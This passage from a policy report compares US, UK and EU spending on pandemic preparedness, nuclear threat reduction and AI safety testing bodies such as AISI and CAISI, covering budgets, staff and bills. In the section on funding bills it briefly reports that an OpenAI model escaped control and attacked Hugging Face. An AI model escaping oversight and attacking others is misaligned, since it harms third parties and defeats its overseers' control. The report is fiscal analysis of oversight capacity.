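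ASPR's 2027 request for flu lists vaccine factories that use eggs, cells or recombinant protein. These methods are proven, and the stocks they produce could be useful on the first day of a flu pandemic, but the methods would be less useful against a virus that nobody has planned for. BARDA's appropriation doesn't reflect any of this. Congress raised it from $1,015 million to $1,050 million for the year after the cancellations, so the enacted sums alone would suggest that the country's vaccine development effort had grown slightly.

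### Regular and emergency money

CDC's funding history shows how far emergency money exceeds the regular budget. The chart uses figures from the Congressional Research Service, with amounts for single fiscal years before 2024 calculated from the percentage changes the service reports.

| Money for CDC | $ billion | ■ = about $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency: H1N1 flu, 2009 | 2.0 | ■ |
| Regular: each year, fiscal 2011 to 2021 | about 6.5 to 8 | ■■■■ |
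| Emergency: Ebola, fiscal 2015 | 1.8 | ■ |
| Emergency: Zika, fiscal 2016 | 0.4 | too small to show |
| Emergency: Covid-19, from 2020 | over 65 | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ |
| Regular: fiscal 2022 | about 8.3 | ■■■■ |
| Regular: each year, fiscal 2023 to 2026 | 9.2 to 9.3 | ■■■■■ |

The Covid-19 figure combines $25.2 billion that CDC received directly with more than $40 billion in grants that CDC managed from another health department account. The total is about seven times CDC's regular budget for 2026, though it covers several years and Congress later took some of the money back. Most of the money paid for response rather than preparedness.

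Emergency money for Covid-19 left CDC with a larger regular budget, which grew by 9 percent in fiscal 2022 and 11 percent in 2023. It has stayed almost flat in cash since then, which is a cut in real terms. The regular budget had stayed in the same range throughout the previous decade, even after Ebola and Zika. A country that learned from each outbreak would presumably have raised its regular budget after each one, but Covid-19 is the only case on the chart where that clearly happened. Voters' short memories are part of the reason the budget didn't rise after the others.

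Much of the capacity built with emergency money is temporary. Between fiscal 2020 and 2023, ASPR's drug supply office invested more than $18 billion of emergency money in countermeasures and American factories. Its regular budget since then has been $10 million a year. The stockpile's managers closed three warehouses in fiscal 2025, two of which had held protective equipment, and expected to free $48 million for other uses in 2026.

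State and local health departments face a similar drop. CDC's Public Health Infrastructure Grant is giving 107 of them about $5 billion over five years to hire staff and replace old data systems. Most of that money comes from the 2021 Covid-19 relief law, which provided roughly $3.5 billion for the programme and related data work. The grants end on 30 November 2027, and the Congressional Research Service notes that there may be no money for the new staff after that. In CDC's regular 2026 budget, Congress provided $360 million for public health infrastructure and capacity, much less than the grants provide in a year.

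Emergency money also tends to come late. In February 2016 President Obama asked Congress for money to fight Zika, and Congress passed it at the end of September, after the summer mosquito season. During the Zika, Ebola and H1N1 outbreaks, the health department couldn't draw on the disaster fund that pays for hurricane relief. In 2018 Congress therefore created a reserve at CDC that officials can use as soon as an infectious disease emergency begins or seems imminent.

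This reserve had $541 million available in March 2026. That would have covered everything Congress gave CDC for Zika, about a third of what it gave for Ebola, and less than 1 percent of the Covid-19 money. Congress put in $600 million of emergency money in 2020 and added $25 million a year in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. An older reserve, the Public Health Emergency Fund, has a balance of $56,508.

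### Britain, the European Union and international bodies

Britain's Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 put the government's spending on biological security at about £1.5 billion a year, the nearest British equivalent to the White House's broad count. That sum covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks across several departments, including the UK Health Security Agency. It comes to very roughly $28 a head at $1.25 to the pound, compared with about $36 a head in the American count for fiscal 2022. Each government chose its own scope, so the gap is too small to show which spends more per person. British ministers put a pandemic at the top of their risk register, but that doesn't appear to have made them spend much more per person than the US government, which publishes no such ranking.

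The European Commission created its Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) in 2021, partly in response to the scramble for Covid-19 vaccines. HERA's planned budget for 2022 to 2027 is €6 billion, about €1 billion a year, to develop, buy and stockpile countermeasures. This is only part of European spending, because national governments run most health services and hold their own stocks.

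The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the international response to outbreaks. In May 2025 its member states approved a two-year base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21 percent below the $5.3 billion originally proposed. The main reason was that the United States, its largest government donor, was leaving. It announced its withdrawal in January 2025 and left a year later. The base budget covers everything from childbirth to cancer and averages $2.1 billion a year, slightly less than Congress gave BARDA, BioShield and pandemic flu for fiscal 2026. The budget is a ceiling, and WHO has to raise the money, so it may spend less.

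Two newer bodies pay for preparedness directly. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, helps poorer countries improve their laboratories, disease reporting and health workforce. Its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, came to $885 million. In 2021 the panel advising the G20 called for at least $15 billion a year in extra international public money over five years. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, set out a $3.5 billion plan for 2022 to 2026 that aimed to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Donors pledged about $1.5 billion at CEPI's main fundraising summit in March 2022.

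The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing or holding biological weapons, has the smallest budget. Its support unit in Geneva has four staff. Toby Ord noted in 2020 that the convention's annual budget was $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The unit is small mainly because governments have given it so little to do. The convention has no inspectors, and negotiations to create an inspection system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A budget ten times larger would let the unit help more countries write and enforce national laws against these weapons, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to enter a suspicious laboratory.

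## AI safety institutes: budgets and staff

The public bodies that test advanced AI are larger and better funded than the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, but most still depend on the companies they examine for access. Governments began founding these bodies in 2023, usually as "AI safety institutes". A narrow count of AI safety spending naturally starts with them, because much of their work is looking for dangerous abilities in AI systems. Few publish a current budget, though, and people quote at least four different budget figures for the American institute in a single year.

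### Britain's flat budget

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It tests models, does its own research and pays for research elsewhere. It isn't a regulator, so it relies on agreements with developers for access to their models. When ministers renamed it in 2025, they also directed it to focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech.

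In October 2025 DSIT (2025) published its planned research budgets up to 2029-30. AISI's budget falls 9 percent in cash terms, from £66 million in 2025-26 to £60 million in 2026-27, and stays there until 2029-30, for a total of £240 million over those four years. A footnote gives the purpose as "to maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the £60 million of 2029-30 will buy what £55.4 million bought in 2025-26, a real-terms cut of 16 percent from 2025-26.

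The department's total research budget grows faster than prices over the same period. Of the nine lines in the plan, only AISI's and the payment for EU programmes are lower in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, more than doubles, from £184 million to £400 million. AISI's four-year budget is 0.4 percent of the £58.5 billion total.

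DSIT warns that actual spending may differ from these figures because it may move money between years and programmes, so AISI could end up with more. Still, this budget is harder to explain as an accident than most American ones. Ministers set it for four years at once, when they had more research money to hand out, and explained that it would keep the institute going at its present size. That fits the true-ranking view fairly well, although ministers could decide to maintain the institute without asking how large the danger is.

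By the spring of 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the department's annual report, DSIT (2026). It had also signed access agreements with the major developers and released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. The department calls AISI, its own institute, the world's leading government body for AI safety and security research. An outside survey from 2024, CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, also put AISI first. Some developers told CFG, a European think tank, that they worked with AISI because it did the best work.

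AISI has £60 million and at least 100 technical staff, which is at most £600,000 per technical staff member. Their salaries would use only part of that, and the rest has to cover computing, support staff and research contracts.

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Canada's safety institute, ARIA, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and by February 2026 the total was £27 million, of which OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million. Adding this total to AISI's budget would be misleading, because part of it is private and part comes from public bodies that already count it elsewhere.

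### Why CAISI has so many budgets

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. For fiscal 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million through CAISI, according to the appropriations newsletter Federal Budget IQ. CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

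NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the $11 million as CAISI's existing base, before the increase the President requested. NIST also records $56 million for all its AI work in 2026, $1 million above the minimum Congress set. That extra $1 million may be the same money as the extra $1 million in CAISI's base.

IFP's figure reaches $15 million by including a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computer systems. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. The government granted it before the AI Action Plan existed and for a narrower purpose, mainly building tools to test AI that federal agencies might use. IFP counts it because the work overlaps with the plan. The $15 million is the best of these figures for what CAISI could spend in 2026, but it is 50% more than Congress regularly provides.

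The fiscal 2027 request for CAISI is $27 million in the budget submission and $28 million in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026), a June presentation by the heads of NIST's budget and policy offices. Both give NIST a total of $73 million for AI, $17 million more than in 2026. The submission counts $0.9 million of that increase as an inflation adjustment to NIST's 2026 AI funding and requests the other $16.1 million for CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* treats the whole $17 million as growth in CAISI. Both figures have official backing, but the $28 million seems to include an inflation allowance for the rest of NIST's AI work.

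| Figure | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Most that NIST may spend through CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Enacted |
| $11 million | CAISI's base in the 2027 request | Starting point for the request |
| $15 million | The $10 million plus half of a two-year loan | Available in fiscal 2026 |
| $55 million | Least that NIST must spend on all AI work, including CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Enacted |
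| $27 million or $28 million | CAISI, fiscal 2027 | Requested |
| $20 million a year | CAISI, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation in a committee bill |

An Associated Press report from November 2026, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of that of AISI, its British counterpart. This matches budgets of $10 million and £60 million at $1.35 to the pound. Including the loan and using AISI's £66 million from the year before makes the ratio about one to six. Spending on all of NIST's AI work is around two thirds of AISI's budget, but that work includes benchmarks and standards for ordinary commercial uses, so the comparison makes US spending on AI safety look larger than it is.

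### What the President and Congress want

The request for CAISI stands out because the President wants to shrink the rest of NIST. Excluding projects added by individual members of Congress, NIST's budget would fall from $1,184 million in fiscal 2026 to $854 million in 2027, a cut of 28 percent. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. AI is the only laboratory programme that would get more than an adjustment for inflation.

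It is less clear whether it did so out of fear of catastrophe. NIST's justification opens with faster innovation, the spread of American AI abroad and "dominance over foreign competitors". It then assigns $11 million of the increase to rapid tests of American and foreign models for abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security, including cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations, which NIST links to free speech and American values. A strict narrow count would include the $11 million and perhaps only part of the $5 million.

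The House committee's bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, close to the $729 million requested. The committee reported the bill on 13 May, according to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations. Gates and Szakal's summary of the bill has no separate line for CAISI, so the similar totals don't show that the House accepted the increase requested for CAISI.

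The Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft on 12 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and two other agencies as a way to make the country more competitive. Until one of the two bills becomes law, a stopgap mostly holds CAISI's funding at its 2026 rate. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so CAISI may well have less to spend this winter than last.

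### Bills to make the centre permanent

No law establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary could reorganise or close it. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, that would establish the centre in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), which is less than the President requested for fiscal 2027.

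Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know what the centre needs. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured a higher sum but didn't want to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, later said she would have supported the $100 million.

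In July the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte at a hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". That week OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte cited the attack as proof that CAISI's work was urgent, and again said CAISI would need close to $100 million a year.

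Almost nobody with a say in the budget defends $10 million as the right amount. The President wants nearly three times as much, the committee chairman wants more than $20 million, and the bill's sponsor wants ten times the current sum. An April letter to House appropriators from the advocacy group ARI (2026) and 25 other organisations, including a software industry association, requested an increase. These positions are evidence against reading the $10 million, which Congress has simply repeated for three years, as a considered judgment of the danger.

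The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan (2026), would write CAISI into law, along with rules for the most advanced models, and override many state AI laws. If Congress took this route, CAISI would matter more, because fewer state regulators would be watching the same companies.

### What $84 million would pay for

IFP reached its $84 million figure by listing the tasks that the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary gave CAISI and estimating the staff each would need. It also spoke to organisations that test AI and compared its numbers with AISI's staffing.

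| Part of the estimate | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Hiring leading researchers and working with outside ones | 3.5 |
| Building tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Tracking AI progress and running the tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing results, international standards, work with industry | 10.2 |
| Leadership and support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | about 32 |
| Total | 84 |

Most of these sums are based on IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. IFP then adds 10 percent for other overheads, 10 percent for contracts and grants, and 8 percent for computing. The total would pay for about 160 to 190 people, which is plausible given that AISI has 100 or more technical staff. Obernolte's $100 million is a similar amount.

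The computing figure is the most doubtful part of the estimate. Eight percent comes to less than $6 million a year, and tests that let an AI system work for hours on a simulated attack use much more computing than a list of questions does. This would make the estimate too low. But IFP also applies one high salary to everyone, including administrators, and expects the cost of building tests to fall once the first set exists, which would make the estimate too high. Nobody has published a rival estimate in similar detail.

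The cheaper version of the centre would cost $26 million, almost the same as the President's request. This version would run basic tests for the most serious dangers and do little with foreign institutes or industry. The White House prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, so it doesn't reflect what the government learned from that episode.

IFP also points out that the executive branch needn't wait for Congress. It estimates that about 70 percent of NIST's main research account is flexible, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses. Using this money would mean taking it from other laboratories in a year when the President already wants to cut their budgets.

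### CAISI's staff and its year without a director

The NIST budget does not list CAISI's staff separately. NIST has 93 positions for all its AI work in fiscal 2026, which it expects to amount to 82 full-time equivalents. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, $10 million would employ at most 28 people and $15 million about 43, if none of the money went to computing.

The request would add 34 posts, or 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because hiring takes time. They include ten research and evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. Most would earn $143,913 or $169,279, well below the salary IFP thinks necessary. People with these skills can earn far more at an AI company, as Kratsios said at the July hearing, where he suggested bringing experts in for limited "tours of duty". Pay and benefits account for about a third of the increase. Most of the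 rest would go to contractors, equipment and other running costs.

NIST has recently had trouble using its AI funding. In fiscal 2025 it committed $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI, and had 67 full-time-equivalent staff for 81 posts. It carried the rest of the money into 2026, when it planned to commit $70 million. These figures suggest that staff were at least as scarce as money in 2025, but they cover all of NIST's AI work and don't show how much of the uncommitted money was CAISI's.

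The centre's leadership has also been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST's budget sets a target of eight published test reports on leading models in fiscal 2027 if Congress grants the increase, and four if it doesn't.

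Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by November the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer the AP's questions about the arrangement. A larger appropriation would help the centre hire, but it would not settle who decides which findings are made public.

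### Institutes in other countries

Public information on other governments is limited and often old. The figures in CFG's survey are from 2024 and are mostly one-off set-up sums, so they can't be compared with AISI's annual budget. The table adds later government announcements where they exist. A dash means the source in the last column gives no figure.

| Body | Budget | Period | Staff | Legal power | Source |
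|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million, set-up money | 2024 | More than 125 in 2025, in all roles | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines | CFG; European Commission for staff |
| Japan | Undisclosed in 2024 | – | About 30 in late 2025, with a goal of 200 | None | CFG; Japanese government for staff |
| South Korea | – | From November 2024 | About 30 planned for 2025 | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | South Korean government |
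| Singapore | S$50 million, set-up grant | 2022 | – | None | CFG |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years, 2024 to 2029 | – | None | CFG |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | From early 2026 | – | None | Australian government, 2025 |
| India | ₹205 million for the "safe and trusted AI" part of a larger programme | Five years from 2024 | – ; works through universities | None | Indian cabinet decision, 2024 |
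| France | Undisclosed in 2024 | – | – ; draws on existing public laboratories | None | CFG |
| China | Undisclosed | From February 2025 | Undisclosed; a network of existing institutes | None of its own; other agencies regulate AI | Chinese launch announcement |

The EU AI Office's head count doesn't compare well with AISI's technical staff, because its employees write guidance and enforce a law covering many kinds of AI. CFG noted that the office still had no head of AI safety more than 100 days after its launch, and suggested leaving the testing work to a separate, more scientific body. Unlike AISI, though, the office can compel developers to hand over information, a power that budget figures don't reflect.

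Several of the other institutes are partnerships of existing laboratories. Their governments may have no separate budget to disclose, because universities or national laboratories pay the researchers' salaries. A blank in the table is therefore weak evidence of neglect. Canada has the clearest commitment after Britain's, at an average of C$10 million a year. India's ₹205 million, about $2.4 million at ₹85 to the dollar, covers five years.

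### Safety research outside the institutes

Governments also pay for AI safety research through their ordinary science funders. The largest British example is ARIA's Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024. Its researchers want to build a "gatekeeper" for AI systems that run things such as power grids. Engineers would describe the system and its limits mathematically, and the gatekeeper would let an AI act only if it could produce a computer-checkable proof that the action stays within those limits. Spread over four years, the programme's annual funding would equal about a quarter of AISI's annual budget. DSIT's research plan gives only a single total for ARIA each year, so it doesn't show how much of the growth in ARIA's budget to £400 million will go to safety.

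In the United States the natural funder is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports most university computer science. In 2023 it opened a $20 million programme on safe learning-enabled systems, partly with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. Other grants touch on safety under headings such as trustworthy AI, but the NSF doesn't separate research that makes models safer from research that makes them more useful in its accounts. SCSP's complaint about patchy federal reporting fully applies here.

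House appropriators would cut the NSF's budget by 20 percent in fiscal 2027, while senators propose a modest increase (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). A cut of that size could remove more safety research than the increase for CAISI would add, and the loss would not appear in a table of AI safety spending.

The House Science Committee has also voted 29 to 0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives academics computing power and data. Obernolte presented it as a way to keep advanced research going outside large companies, including work on safe and trustworthy AI. Its users could equally build more capable systems, so it belongs only in a broad count of AI safety spending, if in any.

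### Public money to promote and buy AI

The same governments spend much more on getting AI built and used. In July 2026 American agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects under the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to speed up scientific research with AI (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), so the administration is shifting a shrinking science budget towards AI.

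Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 to back British AI companies with up to £500 million. Canada announced a C$50 million AI safety institute in 2024 as part of a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing power. India funds its AI safety work from a ₹104 billion AI programme.

| Government | Safety | Promotion | Promotion for each unit of safety money |
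|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI, £240 million, 2026-27 to 2029-30, planned | Sovereign AI Unit, up to £500 million | About 2 |
| Canada | Safety institute, C$50 million over five years | Rest of the 2024 package, C$2.35 billion | 47 |
| India | Safety part, ₹205 million over five years | Rest of the programme, about ₹103.5 billion | About 500 |
| US | CAISI, $10 million, fiscal 2026, enacted | Genesis Mission, over $5 billion, committed | 500, or 100 if the pledge covers five years |

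The British ratio is too low because it omits government spending on supercomputers, skills programmes and much else that promotes AI. The American ratio compares a figure for one year with a pledge that probably covers several. But no plausible correction would bring the American ratio close to the British one.

Federal purchases of AI are larger still. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched new federal contracts for the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 dated between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could be worth $91.8 billion if agencies use every option. The Pentagon accounts for 99 percent of that potential value. Agencies had committed $675 million under the previous batch, which covered about 20 months.

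The method is crude because it counts the full value of a large contract that mentions AI only in passing, and it misses software whose description omits the term. The $91.8 billion is a maximum, and agencies may spend far less. Even the smaller figure comes to nearly $2.9 billion a year, almost 290 times what Congress allows CAISI.

These ratios can mislead because buying software for an army costs more than checking whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A government could spend the right amount on both and still have a ratio in the hundreds. IFP's comparison of CAISI's funding with the cost of its tasks is more useful. In fiscal 2026, even with the loan, the centre had 18 percent of what IFP thinks those tasks require.

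The spending on promotion, including Genesis and the Pentagon contracts, closely fits the AI Action Plan's aim of American dominance. The gap between stated aims and spending is in the testing tasks that the plan gives CAISI. Each new contract also adds to the systems that need testing. If Congress granted the full $27 million, CAISI would have just under one cent for every dollar that agencies have been committing to AI contracts.

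## The three budgets side by side

CAISI's budget is tiny compared with what the government spends on buying AI and what Congress provides for the other two risks. For fiscal 2026 Congress enacted $2,367 million for NNSA's threat reduction programmes, $3,692.6 million for ASPR and $10 million for CAISI. For every dollar that went to CAISI, threat reduction got $237 and ASPR got $369.

| United States, fiscal 2026, enacted, narrow count | $ million | Per resident | Per $1 million of GDP |
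|---|---|---|---|
| ASPR | 3,692.6 | $10.80 | $111 |
| NNSA threat reduction | 2,367 | $6.92 | $71 |
| CAISI | 10 | 3 cents | 30 cents |

The table assumes 342 million residents and a GDP of $33.3 trillion. The GDP figure is derived from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which puts a $1,072.7 billion defence bill at 3.22 percent of GDP. That figure is probably for fiscal 2027, so the 2026 shares of GDP may be slightly too low. Counting half of the government technology loan would raise CAISI's budget to $15 million and reduce the ratio to 158 to 246 to 1.

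### Wider counts

Narrow counts can understate spending on a risk, so the next table uses broader counts for all three. The broad AI figure is the $55 million Congress set aside for all of NIST's AI work, which appears in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), the April request from ARI and its partners. The broad pandemic figure is the White House's total for fiscal 2022, the most recent enacted sum it has published for the whole government.

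| US count | Nuclear risk | Pandemics | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $2.4 billion | $3.7 billion | $10 million | 237 : 369 : 1 |
| Broad, without deterrence | $4.3 billion: NNSA and Pentagon threat reduction, guarding and moving warheads | $12.1 billion | $55 million | 79 : 220 : 1 |
| Broad, with NNSA's whole weapons account | $23.0 billion | $12.1 billion | $55 million | 419 : 220 : 1 |

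Whether pandemics or nuclear risk has the larger budget depends on what is counted. Including all of CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) puts pandemics back ahead. ASPPH, an association of public health schools, lists $9.1 billion for CDC and $47.2 billion for NIH in fiscal 2026. Adding ASPR brings the total to $60 billion, though much of that is for things like cancer research. Including the Pentagon's nuclear forces then puts nuclear risk ahead again, with about $87 billion requested for the same year.

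AI safety receives the least money under every one of these counts. It would rank higher only if the Genesis Mission or the Pentagon's AI contracts were treated as safety spending, and those pay for building and using AI. AI safety therefore stays last under any reasonable change of scope, while the order of pandemics and nuclear risk depends almost entirely on whether spending on warheads is included.

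The gap between ASPR and CAISI is smaller in staff than in money. ASPR has 950 full-time equivalent posts, while CAISI's $10 million would employ at most 28 people, a ratio of about 34 to 1. Most of ASPR's money goes to outside organisations. NNSA doesn't publish separate staff numbers for threat reduction.

The gap also shrinks when each budget is compared with an estimate of what the work would cost. Congress gave CAISI 12 percent of the $84 million a year that IFP thinks its tasks require, or 18 percent with the loan. ASPR estimates that vaccines, drugs and tests will require $53.5 billion over fiscal 2027 to 2029, and flat funding would cover 37 percent of that. By this measure, pandemic countermeasures are two or three times better funded than AI testing, rather than 369 times.

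The comparison is rough, since a think tank wrote one estimate and the agencies that would receive the money wrote the other.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU publish fewer comparable figures, and neither publishes a total for nuclear threat reduction like NNSA's. The table below therefore shows British spending on nuclear weapons and has no nuclear line for the EU. It uses round numbers for population (69 million and 450 million) and GDP (£3 trillion and €18 trillion).

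| Budget | Period and stage | Sum | Per resident | Per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK biological security, broad count | A year, as stated in 2023 | £1.5 billion | £22 | £500 |
| AISI | 2026-27, planned | £60 million | 87p | £20 |
| UK nuclear enterprise | 2024-25, spent | £10.9 billion | £158 | £3,600 |
| HERA, the EU's health emergency authority | Yearly average for 2022 to 2027, planned | €1 billion | €2.20 | €56 |
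| EU AI Office | 2024, set-up money | €46.5 million | 10 cents | €2.60 |

Britain spends 25 times as much on biological security as on AISI. The equivalent American ratio, which also counts pandemic spending broadly and AI spending narrowly, is 1,210 to 1. The two countries spend fairly similar amounts per person on biological threats, so nearly all of the difference comes from AI spending. As a share of GDP, AISI's budget is about 67 times CAISI's.

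The EU's ratio is 22 to 1, but it is less reliable because HERA's budget omits national spending and the AI Office's set-up money also paid for work unrelated to catastrophes.

### Six possible orders

One way to test whether governments mean what they say is to check whether they rank the three risks in the same order as they fund them. No government in these tables has published a complete ranking, so only a partial test is possible. Britain scores a pandemic above a nuclear strike between other countries, yet its nuclear weapons budget is seven times its biological security budget. These facts don't necessarily conflict, because the weapons exist mainly to deter an attack on Britain and its allies, and Britain keeps its score for that risk secret.

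Even a full ranking would not help much. Three items can be arranged in only six orders, so a government that set its budgets at random would match its own ranking of the risks one time in six. The American figures produce two different orders, depending on whether warheads count, so an analyst who accepts either order has a one in three chance of finding a match. With only two scored risks, as in Britain, the chance is one in two.

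Matches in several countries would be better evidence if the countries had decided independently, but allies copy one another's institutions and sign the same declarations. Ranking the budgets also ignores their size. Budgets of $3 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion would fall in the same order as the American narrow count but would suggest a different view of AI.

A mismatch also proves little, because protecting against some risks costs more than protecting against others. That can explain a large gap between the pandemic and AI budgets, but the actual American gap is twelve times the thirty-to-one gap in Shulman and Thornley's list of programmes.

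### Whether the money moved after the words

Changes in a budget are better evidence of a government's priorities than its level, because somebody has to decide to raise or cut a sum, while an old one can stay the same for years without anyone reconsidering it. The table compares what Congress did in fiscal 2026 with what the President asked for next.

| US budget | Enacted, fiscal 2025 to 2026 | Requested, fiscal 2026 to 2027 | Requested change, $ million |
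|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA threat reduction | −1% | +1% | +23 |
| ASPR | +2% | −10% | −356 |
| CAISI | 0 | +155%, from a base of $11 million | +17 |
| Nuclear weapons (NNSA) | +6% | +35% | +7,063 |

The weapons figures come from the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and exclude the one-off money from the 2025 law. With that money included, the rise would be 26 percent in 2026 and 13 percent in 2027. ASPR's 2025 figure excludes $7 million in flu money for another health office and $20 million left over from earlier years, both of which appear in ASPR's operating plan (ASPR 2026). With both included, ASPR's budget rose by only 1 percent in 2026.

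Percentages make changes to small budgets look large. In dollars, the 155 percent increase for CAISI is smaller than the 1 percent increase for threat reduction, and the proposed cut to ASPR is about twenty times the size of the CAISI increase. With NIST's other figure for the request, $27 million, the CAISI increase is 145 percent.

A fairer measure compares the proposed change in each programme's budget with the change in its agency's. The President wants to cut NIST's budget by 28 percent, not counting projects added by members of Congress, and more than double CAISI's. He wants to raise NNSA's total budget by 29 percent and threat reduction by 1 percent, which is probably a cut after inflation. By this measure, CAISI has become a higher priority within its agency and threat reduction a lower one.

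CAISI is also the best American example of funding following stated policy. The AI Action Plan gave it a long list of tasks in July 2025, and the next budget request sought money for some of them. But this is evidence only about the President. Congress, which did not write the plan, gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as before. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bills covering NNSA and NIST only on 12 November, six weeks into fiscal 2027, so none of the requested changes is law.

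In January 2022, the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states called reducing strategic risks one of their foremost responsibilities. The US fiscal 2025 request for threat reduction was $2.47 billion, 4.5 percent below the sum enacted for 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, which implies about $2.59 billion for 2024. By 2026 the budget had fallen by more than 8 percent in cash, and the House committee's bill for 2027 would leave it about a fifth below the 2024 level. The declaration didn't protect threat reduction funding for long. Weapons spending rose over the same period, which supporters of deterrence could count as keeping the promise.

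Pandemics are the clearest case of funding moving in the opposite direction from stated concern. The President proposed cutting ASPR's budget while the agency's own specialists were preparing an estimate that called for far more money. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* reports that many people were criticising the cuts to preparedness during a hantavirus outbreak and an Ebola outbreak in Africa.

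In Britain the money for AI came before the declaration. Ministers announced the taskforce that became AISI in April 2023, about six months before the Bletchley summit, and Britain had no comparable testing body before then. At the summit they promised to continue its 2024-25 level of funding for the rest of the decade, if it could show that it still needed the money. A simple before-and-after comparison shows spending on AI testing rising from almost nothing to tens of millions of pounds a year, but the declaration can't have caused a decision made before it. More likely, the same ministers produced both because they were worried about the same models.

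Since then, funding has not kept up with the technology. AISI's planned budget falls in 2026-27 and then stays flat until 2029-30, although models improved enormously between Bletchley and the plan. If the budget tracks the danger, the lack of an increase needs explaining. One possible explanation is that a team of AISI's size can test the new models as well as the old ones.

The same test isn't possible for the British pandemic figure, because there is no earlier or later estimate to compare with the £1.5 billion. The risk register may allow a new test for nuclear risk. In 2026 the government lowered its rating of the likelihood of a nuclear miscalculation abroad by one band, and the 2027 Spending Review will be the first chance to see whether any budget changes in response.

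### Earlier comparisons

People usually compare these budgets to argue that AI safety needs more money. They often start from a guess by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives advice on careers that help others. 80,000 Hours put worldwide spending on preventing nuclear war at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, including money from outside governments. It thought the unadjusted total was probably $10 billion or more, but lowered it because much of the money protects one country, gives it an advantage over another, or goes to preventing proliferation in ways that have little to do with a war involving hundreds of warheads.

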